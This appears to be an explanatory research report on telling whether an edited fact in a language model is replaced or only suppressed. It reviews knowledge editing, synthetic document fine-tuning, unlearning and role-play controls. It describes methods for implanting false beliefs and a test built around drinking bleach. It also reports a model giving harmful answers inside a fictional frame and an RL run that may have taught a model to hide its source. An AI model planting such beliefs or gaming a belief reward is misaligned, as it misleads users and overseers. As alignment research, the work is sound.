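# How to tell whether an overwritten fact in a language model has been replaced or only suppressed

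## What replacing a fact means and which model to compare with

A large language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Some of those facts later go out of date, and some were wrong to begin with. Researchers also sometimes need a model that holds a false belief, so that they can study how the model acts on it. Knowledge editing methods change a particular fact in a model without retraining it from the start. Many of these methods do get the model to give the new answer. It is harder to find out whether the old answer is gone, because a model that has lost it and a model that has only stopped giving it can look the same in conversation.

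In a widely used example from *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model that had learned from ordinary text that cakes bake at 350°F (about 177°C). They trained it to treat 450°F as the standard temperature. This report calls 350°F the original answer, 450°F the new answer, and the fact overwritten. The word "overwritten" does not specify how the change came about or how deep it goes.

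The documents used to train in the new temperature also contain other claims about baking. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) lists them, including that butter should go into the batter straight from the freezer and that a cake needs a quarter cup of vanilla extract. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave false baking beliefs to models of about a billion parameters, and they count eight such claims. A general change in a model's answers about baking is therefore weak evidence about the temperature in particular.

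### How a model holds a fact

Research on editing usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the Space Needle as its standard example: the Space Needle (subject) is located in (relation) Seattle (object). In the cake example, the subject is cake, the relation is its baking temperature and the object is 350°F. Overwriting changes the object and leaves the subject and relation alone.

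Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next word from this sum at the last token. The weights are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model runs. The activations are the vectors that a given prompt produces. A fact can be stored in the weights without showing up in the activations for a particular prompt.

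Meng and colleagues looked for where facts enter this sum. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored individual vectors to their values from the run without noise to see which brought the answer back. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs mattered far more than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work as a kind of lookup table, which takes the subject's vector as a key and returns properties of that subject. In their account, attention in later layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

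In this picture, an old fact could survive an edit because several middle layers add to the same sum. An edit to one layer might outweigh the others' contributions without removing them.

### Two ways to change the answer

Locate-and-edit methods compute a small change to chosen weights. The best-known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters one MLP matrix so that the key for the subject returns a value that produces the new object, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a later method in this family. It takes a subject, an old object and a new object as input, so they had to split the story about baking into single-sentence claims and enter each one as a separate edit.

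Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants a fact by training a model on documents that treat it as true. The researchers first write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, with reasons and consequences. A language model uses this description to write varied textbooks, news articles and papers that take the temperature for granted. Slocum and colleagues then trained the target model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-word objective as pretraining. Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

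ROME sets what one layer returns for one key. SDF rewards predicting 450°F in documents about baking, and training can achieve this through whatever weight change is easiest. Neither method searches the network for everything that supports 350°F.

Measuring the result takes a finer scale than right or wrong. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, first restricts the comparison to answers of the right kind (for the cake, this would be a list of plausible temperatures) and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. That way a mere change in phrasing does not count as a change in the fact. If p is the rescaled probability of one answer, its log-odds are

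L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are measured here in nats. Even odds are 0 nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose the model at first gives 350°F a probability of 90%, or 2.2 nats. One method lowers this to 1% (−4.6 nats) and another to 0.01% (−9.2 nats). A test that records only the model's top answer would score the two methods alike, although the original answer is about a hundred times less likely after the second method than after the first.

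### Suppressed, replaced and erased

A fact is suppressed when the model no longer gives the original answer, but whatever produced that answer is still in the network and would produce it again if unblocked. A fact is replaced when the model uses the new answer as it uses facts learned in pretraining and no longer treats the original answer as true, even if it can still mention the original. A fact is erased when nobody can recover more about the original answer from the model than from a model that never learned the fact.

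Saying that 450°F has replaced 350°F thus means that 350°F has lost its role and 450°F has gained it. Either can be true without the other. A model might write recipes at 450°F but still work out baking times, energy bills and the risk of burns as though ovens ran at 350°F. In that case, 450°F has gained part of the role, but 350°F still has most of it.

The opposite failure is a model that has lost the old answer without learning a new one. In an extreme case, Zhou sought deeper forgetting by training a small model on wrong answers at a high learning rate, until facts it had once learned stood only about 0.09 nats above facts it had never seen. By then both groups were at chance, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen to about 1,900. Zhou excluded the run because the old facts had lost their advantage only through the model ceasing to work. Any study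 that counts the absence of the old answer as success should also check that the model still works.

A fact can also be replaced without being erased. A person who learns that a childhood belief was false usually remembers having held it, and that memory doesn't mean the correction failed. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake fact in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, one of its reasoning traces mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still ended with 450°F. The trace shows that 350°F is still available to the model, but not that the model treats it as true. A test for replacement has to examine how the model uses the old answer, because the answer's presence alone is weak evidence either way.

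Writers on forgetting tend to use a scale of how much old knowledge remains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural suppression, in which the output stops but the knowledge may persist; partial weakening of internal representations; and "true forgetting", in which the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. A replaced fact has no fixed place on this scale, because the model may retain a good deal about the old value, 350°F, as long as it no longer relies on it.

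### The retraining standard

Machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of training data from a finished model, offers a strict standard to start from. Let D be the training data and F, the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. The yardstick is a model trained from scratch on D without F, written D \ F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. The definition therefore compares distributions of models. If U is the distribution that the unlearning method produces and M(S) is the distribution that training on data S produces, then

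exact unlearning: U = M(D \ F)

approximate unlearning: Dist(U, M(D \ F)) ≤ τ

Dist is some measure of distance, either between weights or between the answers to a chosen set of prompts, and τ is the tolerance.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should be kept for claims of this kind. Much research uses it more loosely, for methods that make certain outputs less likely, scramble the activations on certain topics, train the model to refuse, or filter its outputs. Benchmarks encourage the loose use when they count every failure to give the old answer as success. A model that declined to discuss oven temperatures would get full marks on such a benchmark, but a model retrained without the cake documents would make a guess instead. Shankar and colleagues use the strict standard in their survey and found no method that meets it among the families they reviewed.

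Yoon and colleagues put knowledge editing outside unlearning altogether, because an editor overwrites behaviour and does not remove the influence of data. That seems right, and it means that replacement needs a reference of its own. The natural candidate is a model trained on a corpus that had the new fact all along. Let F′ be the documents in F rewritten so that cakes bake at 450°F, with cookbooks, oven manuals and complaints about burnt sponge all adjusted to match. A fact would then count as replaced if

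Dist(U, M((D \ F) ∪ F′)) ≤ τ

where U now stands for the models that editing or fine-tuning produces.

The adapted standard would still require erasure if the edited model had to match the retrained one on every measure, because a model trained only on 450°F has no earlier belief to retain. To avoid this, F′ can include some text that presents 350°F as advice bakers have abandoned, or Dist can be limited to the uses of a fact, meaning the answers, inferences and decisions that depend on it. It is also unclear where F ends. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer if the remaining data contain it in another form, and a corpus with 350°F removed would still contain many European recipes that give the temperature as 180°C. This is one of several reasons to doubt that the standard is well defined.

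Experimenters can measure a lower limit for the tolerance τ. Zhou planned to treat two models as equivalent if the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answers, which is zero for identical distributions, stayed below 0.03. But models with the same learning history, differing only in the random seed of their training, were already about 0.040 apart, so the planned margin would have classed them as different. Rewording the question moved a single model's answers by 0.191 on average. τ therefore has to allow for ordinary variation between training runs, and anyone claiming equivalence has to name the prompts the claim is based on.

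### Why the reference is rare, and what stands in for it

Researchers don't usually retrain a large model to check one fact, and even repeating only part of the training is expensive. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The faithful way to install a belief is to mix the SDF documents into pretraining, or into mid-training, a further round of text prediction before the model learns to act as an assistant. Every change to the documents then means repeating all the later training, so most researchers apply SDF to the finished assistant.

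Nutter and colleagues built a mid-trained reference from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They trained it on synthetic documents about an AI concerned for animal welfare, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 200,000 examples of instructions and technical problems. For comparison, they applied SDF at the end of training to a control model that had seen only web text in mid-training. Both models gave the invented companies and people in the documents about a 95% probability of being real, so questions about the installed belief alone would not have shown how the models differed. The late-trained model also gave unrelated made-up names a 61% chance of being real, whereas the mid-trained model stayed within 5 points of the control. On a test of school arithmetic, the late-trained model fell to 3%, while the mid-trained model scored 92%.

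The experiment is the closest thing to the adapted standard at this scale, but it doesn't fully fit the cake example. It installed new beliefs rather than overwriting old ones, and its base model had finished ordinary pretraining before it saw the synthetic documents. A cake model mid-trained this way would therefore have learned 350°F first, just like the model it was meant to be compared with.

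Szablewski and colleagues used OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data are all public, and repeated one of its last training stages, in which the model learns to prefer one of two responses. They mixed examples that fit the false baking facts into that stage's data, to approximate data that had agreed with those facts from the start. Tools that read a model's activations often had more trouble finding the planted belief in these models than in models that learned it in a separate round of training at the end. Some apparent signs of a shallow belief in a model's activations may therefore come from late, narrow training, whatever happened to the old fact. In this experiment too, pretraining had already taught the model the usual baking temperature.

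Most studies therefore compare facts within a model or use a setting small enough to control. To test whether the new fact has gained its role, researchers can always compare it with other facts that the same model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues apply this idea in "belief depth", their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like a genuine one. They check whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it holds to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements.

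Claiming that the old fact has lost its role, and especially that it has been erased, requires a never-learned reference, which is either a comparison model that was never taught the original answer or a matched set of facts whose original answers were never taught. Widely known facts can't supply one, so Zhou invented 576 facts. In one of them, the element of something named Myrorak is zoridium. One version of the model is trained on this sentence. A control version is trained on a different statement about Myrorak and on a statement linking zoridium to another name, but never sees the two together. Each fact is taught in some runs and withheld in others, so that an unusually easy name doesn't bias the result. The remaining difference between the two versions is the effect of having learned that one link. However, the model learns invented facts in a short burst of fine-tuning, and it may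 store them differently from something it has seen in thousands of recipes.

Small models trained from scratch give even more control. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then continued training with some of its rules left out. Since they knew every rule, they could check separately whether a model still produced a deleted rule and whether it could still interpret one that appeared in its input. It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models and real facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), when a pretrained model learned new facts about invented people, its recall of older facts collapsed, recovered and later gradually declined, as it had in the controlled setting. When the new facts concerned real products, recall of the older facts never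 recovered, so a method that works on invented material may still fail on real facts.

### What each kind of fact should show

The table shows what the definitions predict for the overwritten cake fact on five kinds of test. It uses three new terms. A truth probe is a simple classifier, trained on a model's activations, that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its output. Relearning savings are how much faster a model relearns a fact than it learns a matched fact for the first time.

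Erasure concerns only the original answer, so the last column doesn't show whether the model has adopted 450°F. The relearning row distinguishes erasure from the other columns, but it can't by itself distinguish suppression from replacement, because a model in which 450°F has replaced 350°F may still retain the old answer and relearn it quickly.

| Test | Suppressed | Replaced | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
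| Answers under varied prompts | 450°F on familiar questions, 350°F on some others | 450°F throughout; 350°F only as something people say or used to say | No more preference for 350°F than in the never-learned reference |
| Related knowledge and decisions | Baking times, oven settings and safety advice still fit 350°F | They fit 450°F about as well as they would if the model had learned it in pretraining | Nothing that depends on having learned 350°F |
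| Internal readouts | A truth probe still classes 350°F as true, or 350°F leads in earlier layers and loses out later | The probe classes 450°F as true and 350°F as false; 350°F may still be readable | No readout finds more about 350°F than in the never-learned reference |
| Recovery by steering, prompting or pruning | A small intervention brings 350°F back, together with what follows from it | 350°F may be mentioned, but is about as hard to restore as a belief as any other falsehood | 350°F returns no more easily than in the never-learned reference |
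| Relearning speed | Clear savings for 350°F | Savings possible, because a memory may remain | No savings |

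## Whether the old answer returns under other prompts

The simplest check on an overwritten fact is to ask about it again in different words. An experimenter questions the model trained on 450°F in many ways and looks for 350°F. If the model gives 350°F as its own answer even once, that is evidence against replacement, because whatever produced the old answer is probably still in the network. If it never does, that is very little evidence about how it would answer prompts outside the sample.

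### What 300 passes show

Suppose a model answers 300 questions without once giving 350°F. If each question independently had a probability p of bringing the old answer back, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore be almost 1%. A recipe service that asked the model a million such questions might get the old answer nearly 10,000 times.

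Test questions are rarely independent, which loosens the bound. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the rewordings of each question pass or fail together, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Suppose all 300 prompts were short questions in English, but 2% of prompts in real use open with a page from an old cookbook. If the model answers 350°F to all of those, it gives the old answer at least 2% of the time in real use, and testing more short questions would never reveal this.

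Whether the old answer returns also depends on how the experimenter selects the model's output. If the model gives the old answer, 350°F, a probability of 1%, it will produce it about three times in 300 sampled answers, but never if the experimenter always takes the most probable answer.

If the prompt mentions the old answer, 350°F, the model may repeat it only because the number is in the prompt. If the model answers 325°F, which is neither the old answer nor the new one, the new answer has failed but the old one hasn't returned. Models also abandon correct answers when a prompt challenges them, so a fair test compares the edited fact with unedited facts that the same model learned in pretraining.

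### Implanted facts under pressure

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility. Nine are "egregious", meaning they contradict basic knowledge. These include the cake temperature and the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Another five concern events shortly before the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. One is that Kansas voters approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. The last five concern events after the cutoff. Pretraining taught the model no answer about those events, so this class can show how well a method teaches a fact but not whether it replaces one.

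The researchers put each fact into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they applied the single-sentence claims as a batch of edits. For SDF, they used the mix of synthetic documents and web pages described earlier.

An unedited model prompted to give the new answer is a useful control. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the original answer is still in the network. If this model passes a test, then a model can pass that test when the old fact is only suppressed.

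Slocum and colleagues then applied four tests:

- An open question about the fact, with no pressure.
- The same kind of question after a warning that the model has just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- A request to find what is wrong in a text that agrees with the false fact.
- A debate of four turns, in which Claude 4 Sonnet points out contradictions and argues for the true fact.

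A language model graded the answers and discarded ambiguous ones, so the results are percentages of the clear answers. The discards matter most for events after the cutoff, where the SDF model declined to answer 20% of open questions and the original model declined 50%.

The warning lowered the SDF models' agreement with the false facts only slightly, but lowered the prompted models' agreement substantially. The SDF models usually failed to find the error in the text, except for the least plausible facts, and they kept most of their positions through the debate. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and giving it many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

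In the Kansas example, the SDF model still answered after the warning that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit answered that voters had defeated it. In the debate, the SDF model cited turnout in rural counties to support its account. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story was full of contradictions, but it never gave the true result. A grader looking for the original answer should not count this concession as a return, because it shows only a loss of confidence in the new answer.

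SDF implanted egregious facts less firmly. The SDF model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a harder test, the researchers described both the true world and the false one in full and asked the model which was more likely to be real. Neither prompting nor SDF produced high agreement with the egregious facts. Agreement with egregious facts also fell substantially when the researchers asked an SDF model to criticise its own earlier answer, and in some cases it fell further when they attributed the answer to a different model.

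How firmly the model held the original answer before the edit is a good predictor of whether that answer returns. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the unedited model assigned to each false answer in a two-way choice. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in editing success between facts. Training on more varied documents also helps with the hard cases. For one egregious fact, a made-up programming convention, agreement on open questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

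The researchers tested a fairly broad range of prompts. They translated the open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and the SDF models agreed with the false facts as often as in English, even though all the training documents were in English. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference either. The sample of facts was much smaller. Even if all five facts in a class had held perfectly, up to 45% of similar facts could still fail to hold, by the same arithmetic as above.

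One kind of prompt did sharply reduce the SDF models' agreement with the implanted fact. In a simulated search task, Slocum and colleagues gave the models a web result with a detailed account of the true fact. They also gave the unedited model a search result describing the false world. For most classes, the unedited model adopted the false account about as often as the SDF model returned to the true one. The SDF models were therefore mostly following the retrieved page, and their return to the true fact reveals little about whether the old answer was still stored.

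### More time to think

A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to notice that an implanted fact conflicts with other things it knows. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six facts in Qwen3-32B, including the cake temperature and the Kansas vote. They lengthened the reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, asking the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day, or forcing an exact number of tokens. In every case they told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was.

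None of the four methods consistently reduced agreement with the false facts. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. In 10% of cases or fewer, the model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning. It usually switched to the true claim when the falsehood was egregious and to the false one when it was more plausible.

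This is weaker evidence than the amount of reasoning suggests, because a model that settles on an answer early and rarely revises it gets roughly one chance to recover the old answer, however long it writes. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little reason to question such beliefs. If so, a later model that had learned to check its own beliefs might fail the test that Qwen3-32B passed.

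Slocum and colleagues conclude from the robustness tests that prompting leaves a model's underlying beliefs unchanged, while SDF produces beliefs that survive reflection. The difference in results between prompting and SDF supports this conclusion for the more plausible facts. For egregious facts such as the cake temperature, a model that no longer uses the old answer when answering questions can often still use it when asked to judge a claim.

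### Edited models and the mention of the old answer

Locate-and-edit methods fail under much milder tests. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the term "superficial editing" for an edit that works on the ordinary prompt but fails when certain text precedes it. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes a sentence about who is president with Trump, but it answers Biden again when the sentence follows the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

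They tried three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the whole original fact. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on facts from CounterFact, a standard set of test edits. Every method in the table scored 100% on the prompts used for editing. For the facts in the Wikipedia test, the paraphrase column gives the share of reworded prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last three columns give the share of prompts on which the model produced the original answer.

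| Method | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Original returns after Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| ROME | 95% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 94% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 84% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues built the test by editing models separately with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, then keeping the prompts that brought back the original answer for at least one of them. These figures therefore don't estimate how often an edit fails in ordinary use. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select prompts, so its 73% shows that prompts that make other methods fail often make it fail too. Across three models and two data sets, its rate after a Wikipedia summary ranged from 27% to 73%.

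ROME had the best paraphrase score in the table, but more than half of the Wikipedia summaries placed before the question still made the model give the original answer. The two tests change different parts of the prompt, the wording of the question and the text before it, so passing one is weak evidence of passing the other.

### Two causes inside the network

To find out how the prefix brings back the old answer, Xie and colleagues ran the same edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with the prefix. They then copied single vectors from the second run into the first and measured the probabilities of the two answers. Copying mattered at the last token of the subject in earlier layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. In those later layers, the copied vector was enough to make the old answer more probable than the new one.

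They examined what the vectors contained with a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer and shows which words that vector already favours. This pointed to two causes:

- The prefix weakens the new answer as it builds up at the subject. Between roughly layers 5 and 15 of Llama 3 8B, the new answer was less probable there than without the prefix. The original answer did not take over at this stage, and it ranked behind the new one throughout the earlier layers.
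- Attention in later layers carries the original answer to the end of the prompt. An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and a few of these heads wrote the original answer strongly into the last token.

Xie and colleagues tested the second cause by silencing the heads that most favoured the original answer. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, the original answer's average probability under these prefixes fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The heads are clearly part of the cause, but the original answer was still more likely than the new one without them. The researchers also broke each head's output matrix into directions and found that a small share of them encoded the original answer. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to that answer lowered its probability from 61% to 49%.

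The result fits the earlier account of ROME. The edit doesn't change the later attention heads, so anything in them that favours the old answer remains.

Copying could also explain these results, because all three prefixes mention or describe the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from earlier in a prompt. A head that copied "Biden" from the prefix would also write "Biden" into the last token, whether or not the model had ever learned that Biden was president. A prefix built around a third answer would help separate the two explanations. For the cake, the experimenter could also run the test with 275°F repeated before the question in place of 350°F. If 275°F came back just as often as 350°F, the model would be copying. If 350°F came back far more often, that would be evidence of a stored preference. The cookbook prompts described above need the same control.

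Xie and colleagues also studied unlearning, using gradient ascent to make text about chosen subjects less probable for Llama 3.2 3B. They selected questions that the model then declined to answer, and optimised text added to the prompts to bring the answers back. A few attention heads in late layers again favoured the original answer. The added text doesn't have to contain the answer, so the heads are less likely to be simply copying it, although the sample was only 50 prompts.

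### Negation and true/false questions

A model can also give the new answer only because the edit tied the words "cake" and "temperature" to 450°F so strongly that the rest of the sentence hardly matters. Such a model would answer every ordinary question about baking as intended, but it would also complete "Cakes are not usually baked at" with 450°F, which a model that had adopted the new fact should not do.

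Negated prompts need their own scoring rule. If 450°F has replaced 350°F in a model, the model can sensibly complete "not usually baked at" with 350°F, so that completion doesn't count as a return of the old answer. A grader that only searched for the old number would wrongly count it as one.

True/false questions work best in pairs. The experimenter asks whether cakes normally bake at 450°F and, separately, whether they normally bake at 350°F. If the fact has been replaced, the model should say yes to the first and no to the second. A model that says yes to both either has added the new answer without giving up the old one or tends to agree with whatever it reads. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by asking similar pairs of questions about unedited facts. The inverse cube example shows why true/false questions are useful, because that model used the new law in calculations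 but rejected it when asked to judge it.

### Pretending to believe

The main objection to all these tests is that the model may be role-playing. A model playing someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will give that temperature consistently under many prompts.

An independent researcher demonstrated the problem while repeating some of the early SDF experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher fine-tuned the model on 10,000 synthetic documents, three times over, to teach it a false fact about honey spoiling. The fine-tuned model scored between 48% and 78% on four tests of belief, two multiple-choice and two open-ended. The unedited model scored 100% on all four when told in the system prompt to pretend that the fact was true.

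The pretending model had learned nothing about honey and still had its original answer. A model can therefore score 100% on these measures even when the old answer is only suppressed. Two other system prompts, which earlier SDF work had used to test whether a belief was real, hardly changed the result. Any study that relies on such measures needs a pretending model as a control, and only the difference between that model and the trained one can count as evidence of belief.

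The same researcher proposed a test that might break the role-play. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending should stop when the pretence would hurt someone. A model that has accepted the false fact should continue, because the false fact implies that there is no danger. The new false fact was that bleach makes a good sports drink, and users in the test questions made clear they were about to drink undiluted bleach. The researcher expected the fine-tuned model to endorse the plan and every other version to object.

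The fine-tuned model did not stand out in this way. This alone would suggest that SDF had taught it to role-play, but a researcher with experience of SDF replied that the bleach model seemed to have learned its fact badly, because it also scored very low on the two free-answer tests. The likely reason was that some of the synthetic documents failed to support the claim or contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues had found that it matters more for documents to state the fact directly and consistently than to be realistic. If the model never accepted the claim about bleach, its result isn't evidence of how a model treats an accepted claim under the threat of harm.

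The reply suggested two remedies. One is to filter out the documents that contradict the fact. The other is to teach a claim that is harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with something else. For example, a model could be taught that uranium is lighter than air, then asked whether it is safe to jump off a building on a block of uranium.

Slocum and colleagues ran their own versions of both controls. In one, they told an unedited model to pretend that the false facts were true. It scored well on open questions and two-way choices, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In the honey result, by contrast, extra instructions made almost no difference. The two tests used different facts and differently worded instructions, and a model told to pretend can follow either of two conflicting instructions. A single warning prompt therefore does not reliably detect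 pretence.

The other control used situations in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm. For subtle facts and for events before the knowledge cutoff, the pretending model agreed with the false fact much less often than the SDF model did. The bleach test was meant to find this pattern, which is good evidence that SDF does more than teach the model a role for these two kinds of fact. But the difference was clear only for those two kinds, and the bleach claim is closer to the egregious facts.

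A model can also stay in a role that leads to harm, so its failure to object doesn't prove belief. The researcher who devised the bleach test found that R1, a reasoning model, would give harmful answers inside a scenario that it described as fictional in its reasoning.

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows that training can teach a model to play a role. They added a notice to each synthetic document saying that its contents were false. The model still absorbed most of the facts, though it absorbed the egregious ones less well. They then trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the facts were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer showed any belief in them. Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

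### A suppressed fact that withstands argument

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to treat any fact supplied in its prompt as its own knowledge. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, fine-tunes one model on synthetic documents about many false facts. Each document follows a short statement of the relevant fact inside a special tag. After training, the researchers put a fact that was not in the training data inside the same tag and ask questions as usual.

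The researchers count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

To test the models under pressure, Sutradhar and Roger asked each one whether the false fact was accurate, then told it that reliable sources disagreed, and finally told it to correct itself. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the false fact at the start and after both challenges. They ran four conversations on each of 80 facts. The original model with the fact in its prompt succeeded in 0.6% of conversations, or about two of 320, while the prompt-conditioned model succeeded in 47%.

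The training documents never covered these 80 facts, and the researchers chose their training settings so that the model would still give its normal answers without the tag. The original answers were therefore still in the network, and by the definitions used here they were suppressed, not replaced. Even so, the model kept to the new answers through two rounds of argument almost half the time, so holding firm in an argument can't by itself show that a new answer has replaced the old one.

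Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact did better under the same challenges and on questions that assumed the true fact, where agreeing with the false fact meant contradicting the user. The gap between the two kinds of model is more informative than either score because it separates the effect of training on a particular fact from a general tendency to stick to whatever the prompt supplies.

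Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. The success rate under pressure rose to 55%. They warn that their measure of belief is harder to trust here because the reward was close to it. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without accepting the fact any more deeply. The problem was extreme in an early training run, where the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief score reached 100%.

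## Whether related knowledge and decisions change with the fact

A model can use a fact learned in pretraining to carry out a task, estimate a related quantity or judge whether another claim is plausible. If 450°F has replaced 350°F, the model should be able to use 450°F in the same ways.

Related facts also matter because the model can use them to recover the old answer. Suppose the model gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes but retains the facts that cakes need a moderate oven and that a moderate oven is about 350°F. It can then combine those two facts to get the old answer of 350°F.

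### What a new baking temperature should change

The table sorts some related facts by what should happen to them once 450°F is the standard temperature.

| Should change | Should stay the same | Left open by the new temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The default setting in code for a smart oven | The boiling point of water | How long a cake takes to bake |
| Advice on avoiding burns in a commercial bakery | The formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius | Whether bakers adjust the batter to suit the heat |
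| The cost of maintaining bakery ovens | The usual temperature for roasting a chicken | Whether old cookbooks recommended 350°F |

The middle column guards against a change that spreads too far. If the model now gives 450°F for everything that goes into an oven, it has learned a loose association with ovens and not a fact about cakes. Answers about the last column shouldn't count either way, because a sensible person who accepted the new temperature could give several different ones. (How much has to follow from a changed fact is partly a philosophical question.)

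SDF settles some of the open questions through the universe context. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, gravity follows an inverse cube law, so either the year has a different length or something else keeps it the same. The universe context can specify which. But if the training documents state a consequence, the model may only be repeating it, so a good test of inference needs consequences that the documents left out.

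### Implanted facts in use

Slocum and colleagues tested their 24 implanted facts in three kinds of use:

- Downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- Causal implications, such as safety rules for a bakery kitchen. The question never mentions the implanted fact.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. One asks for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

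A language model again judged the answers. Prompting and SDF both got the model to use the implanted facts in all three kinds of test, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. On the downstream tasks, the prompted and SDF models often used the false facts in every class except the egregious one, which includes the cake temperature. The unedited model already scored high on events after the knowledge cutoff because the false versions were plausible, so high scores there are weak evidence that a method worked.

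A model can integrate a new fact well even when the original is only suppressed, so these tests can't establish replacement on their own. Prompting only suppresses the original answer, yet the prompted model used the new fact in its work about as readily as the SDF model did.

Much of the apparent inference may be recall. One of the subtle falsehoods is that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When Slocum and colleagues asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the SDF model recommended it and cited a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. The fund and the figure come directly from the universe context, and the prompted model cited them too.

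In another example, the models estimated the yearly tuition income from degrees combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model's estimate was $66 million. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand, but its estimate was $23 million. The AlphaEdit model's estimate was close to that, at $23.4 million, and its answer didn't mention the effect. These are single answers, but they show why a grader should check whether the fact changed the result as well as whether it appeared in the reasoning.

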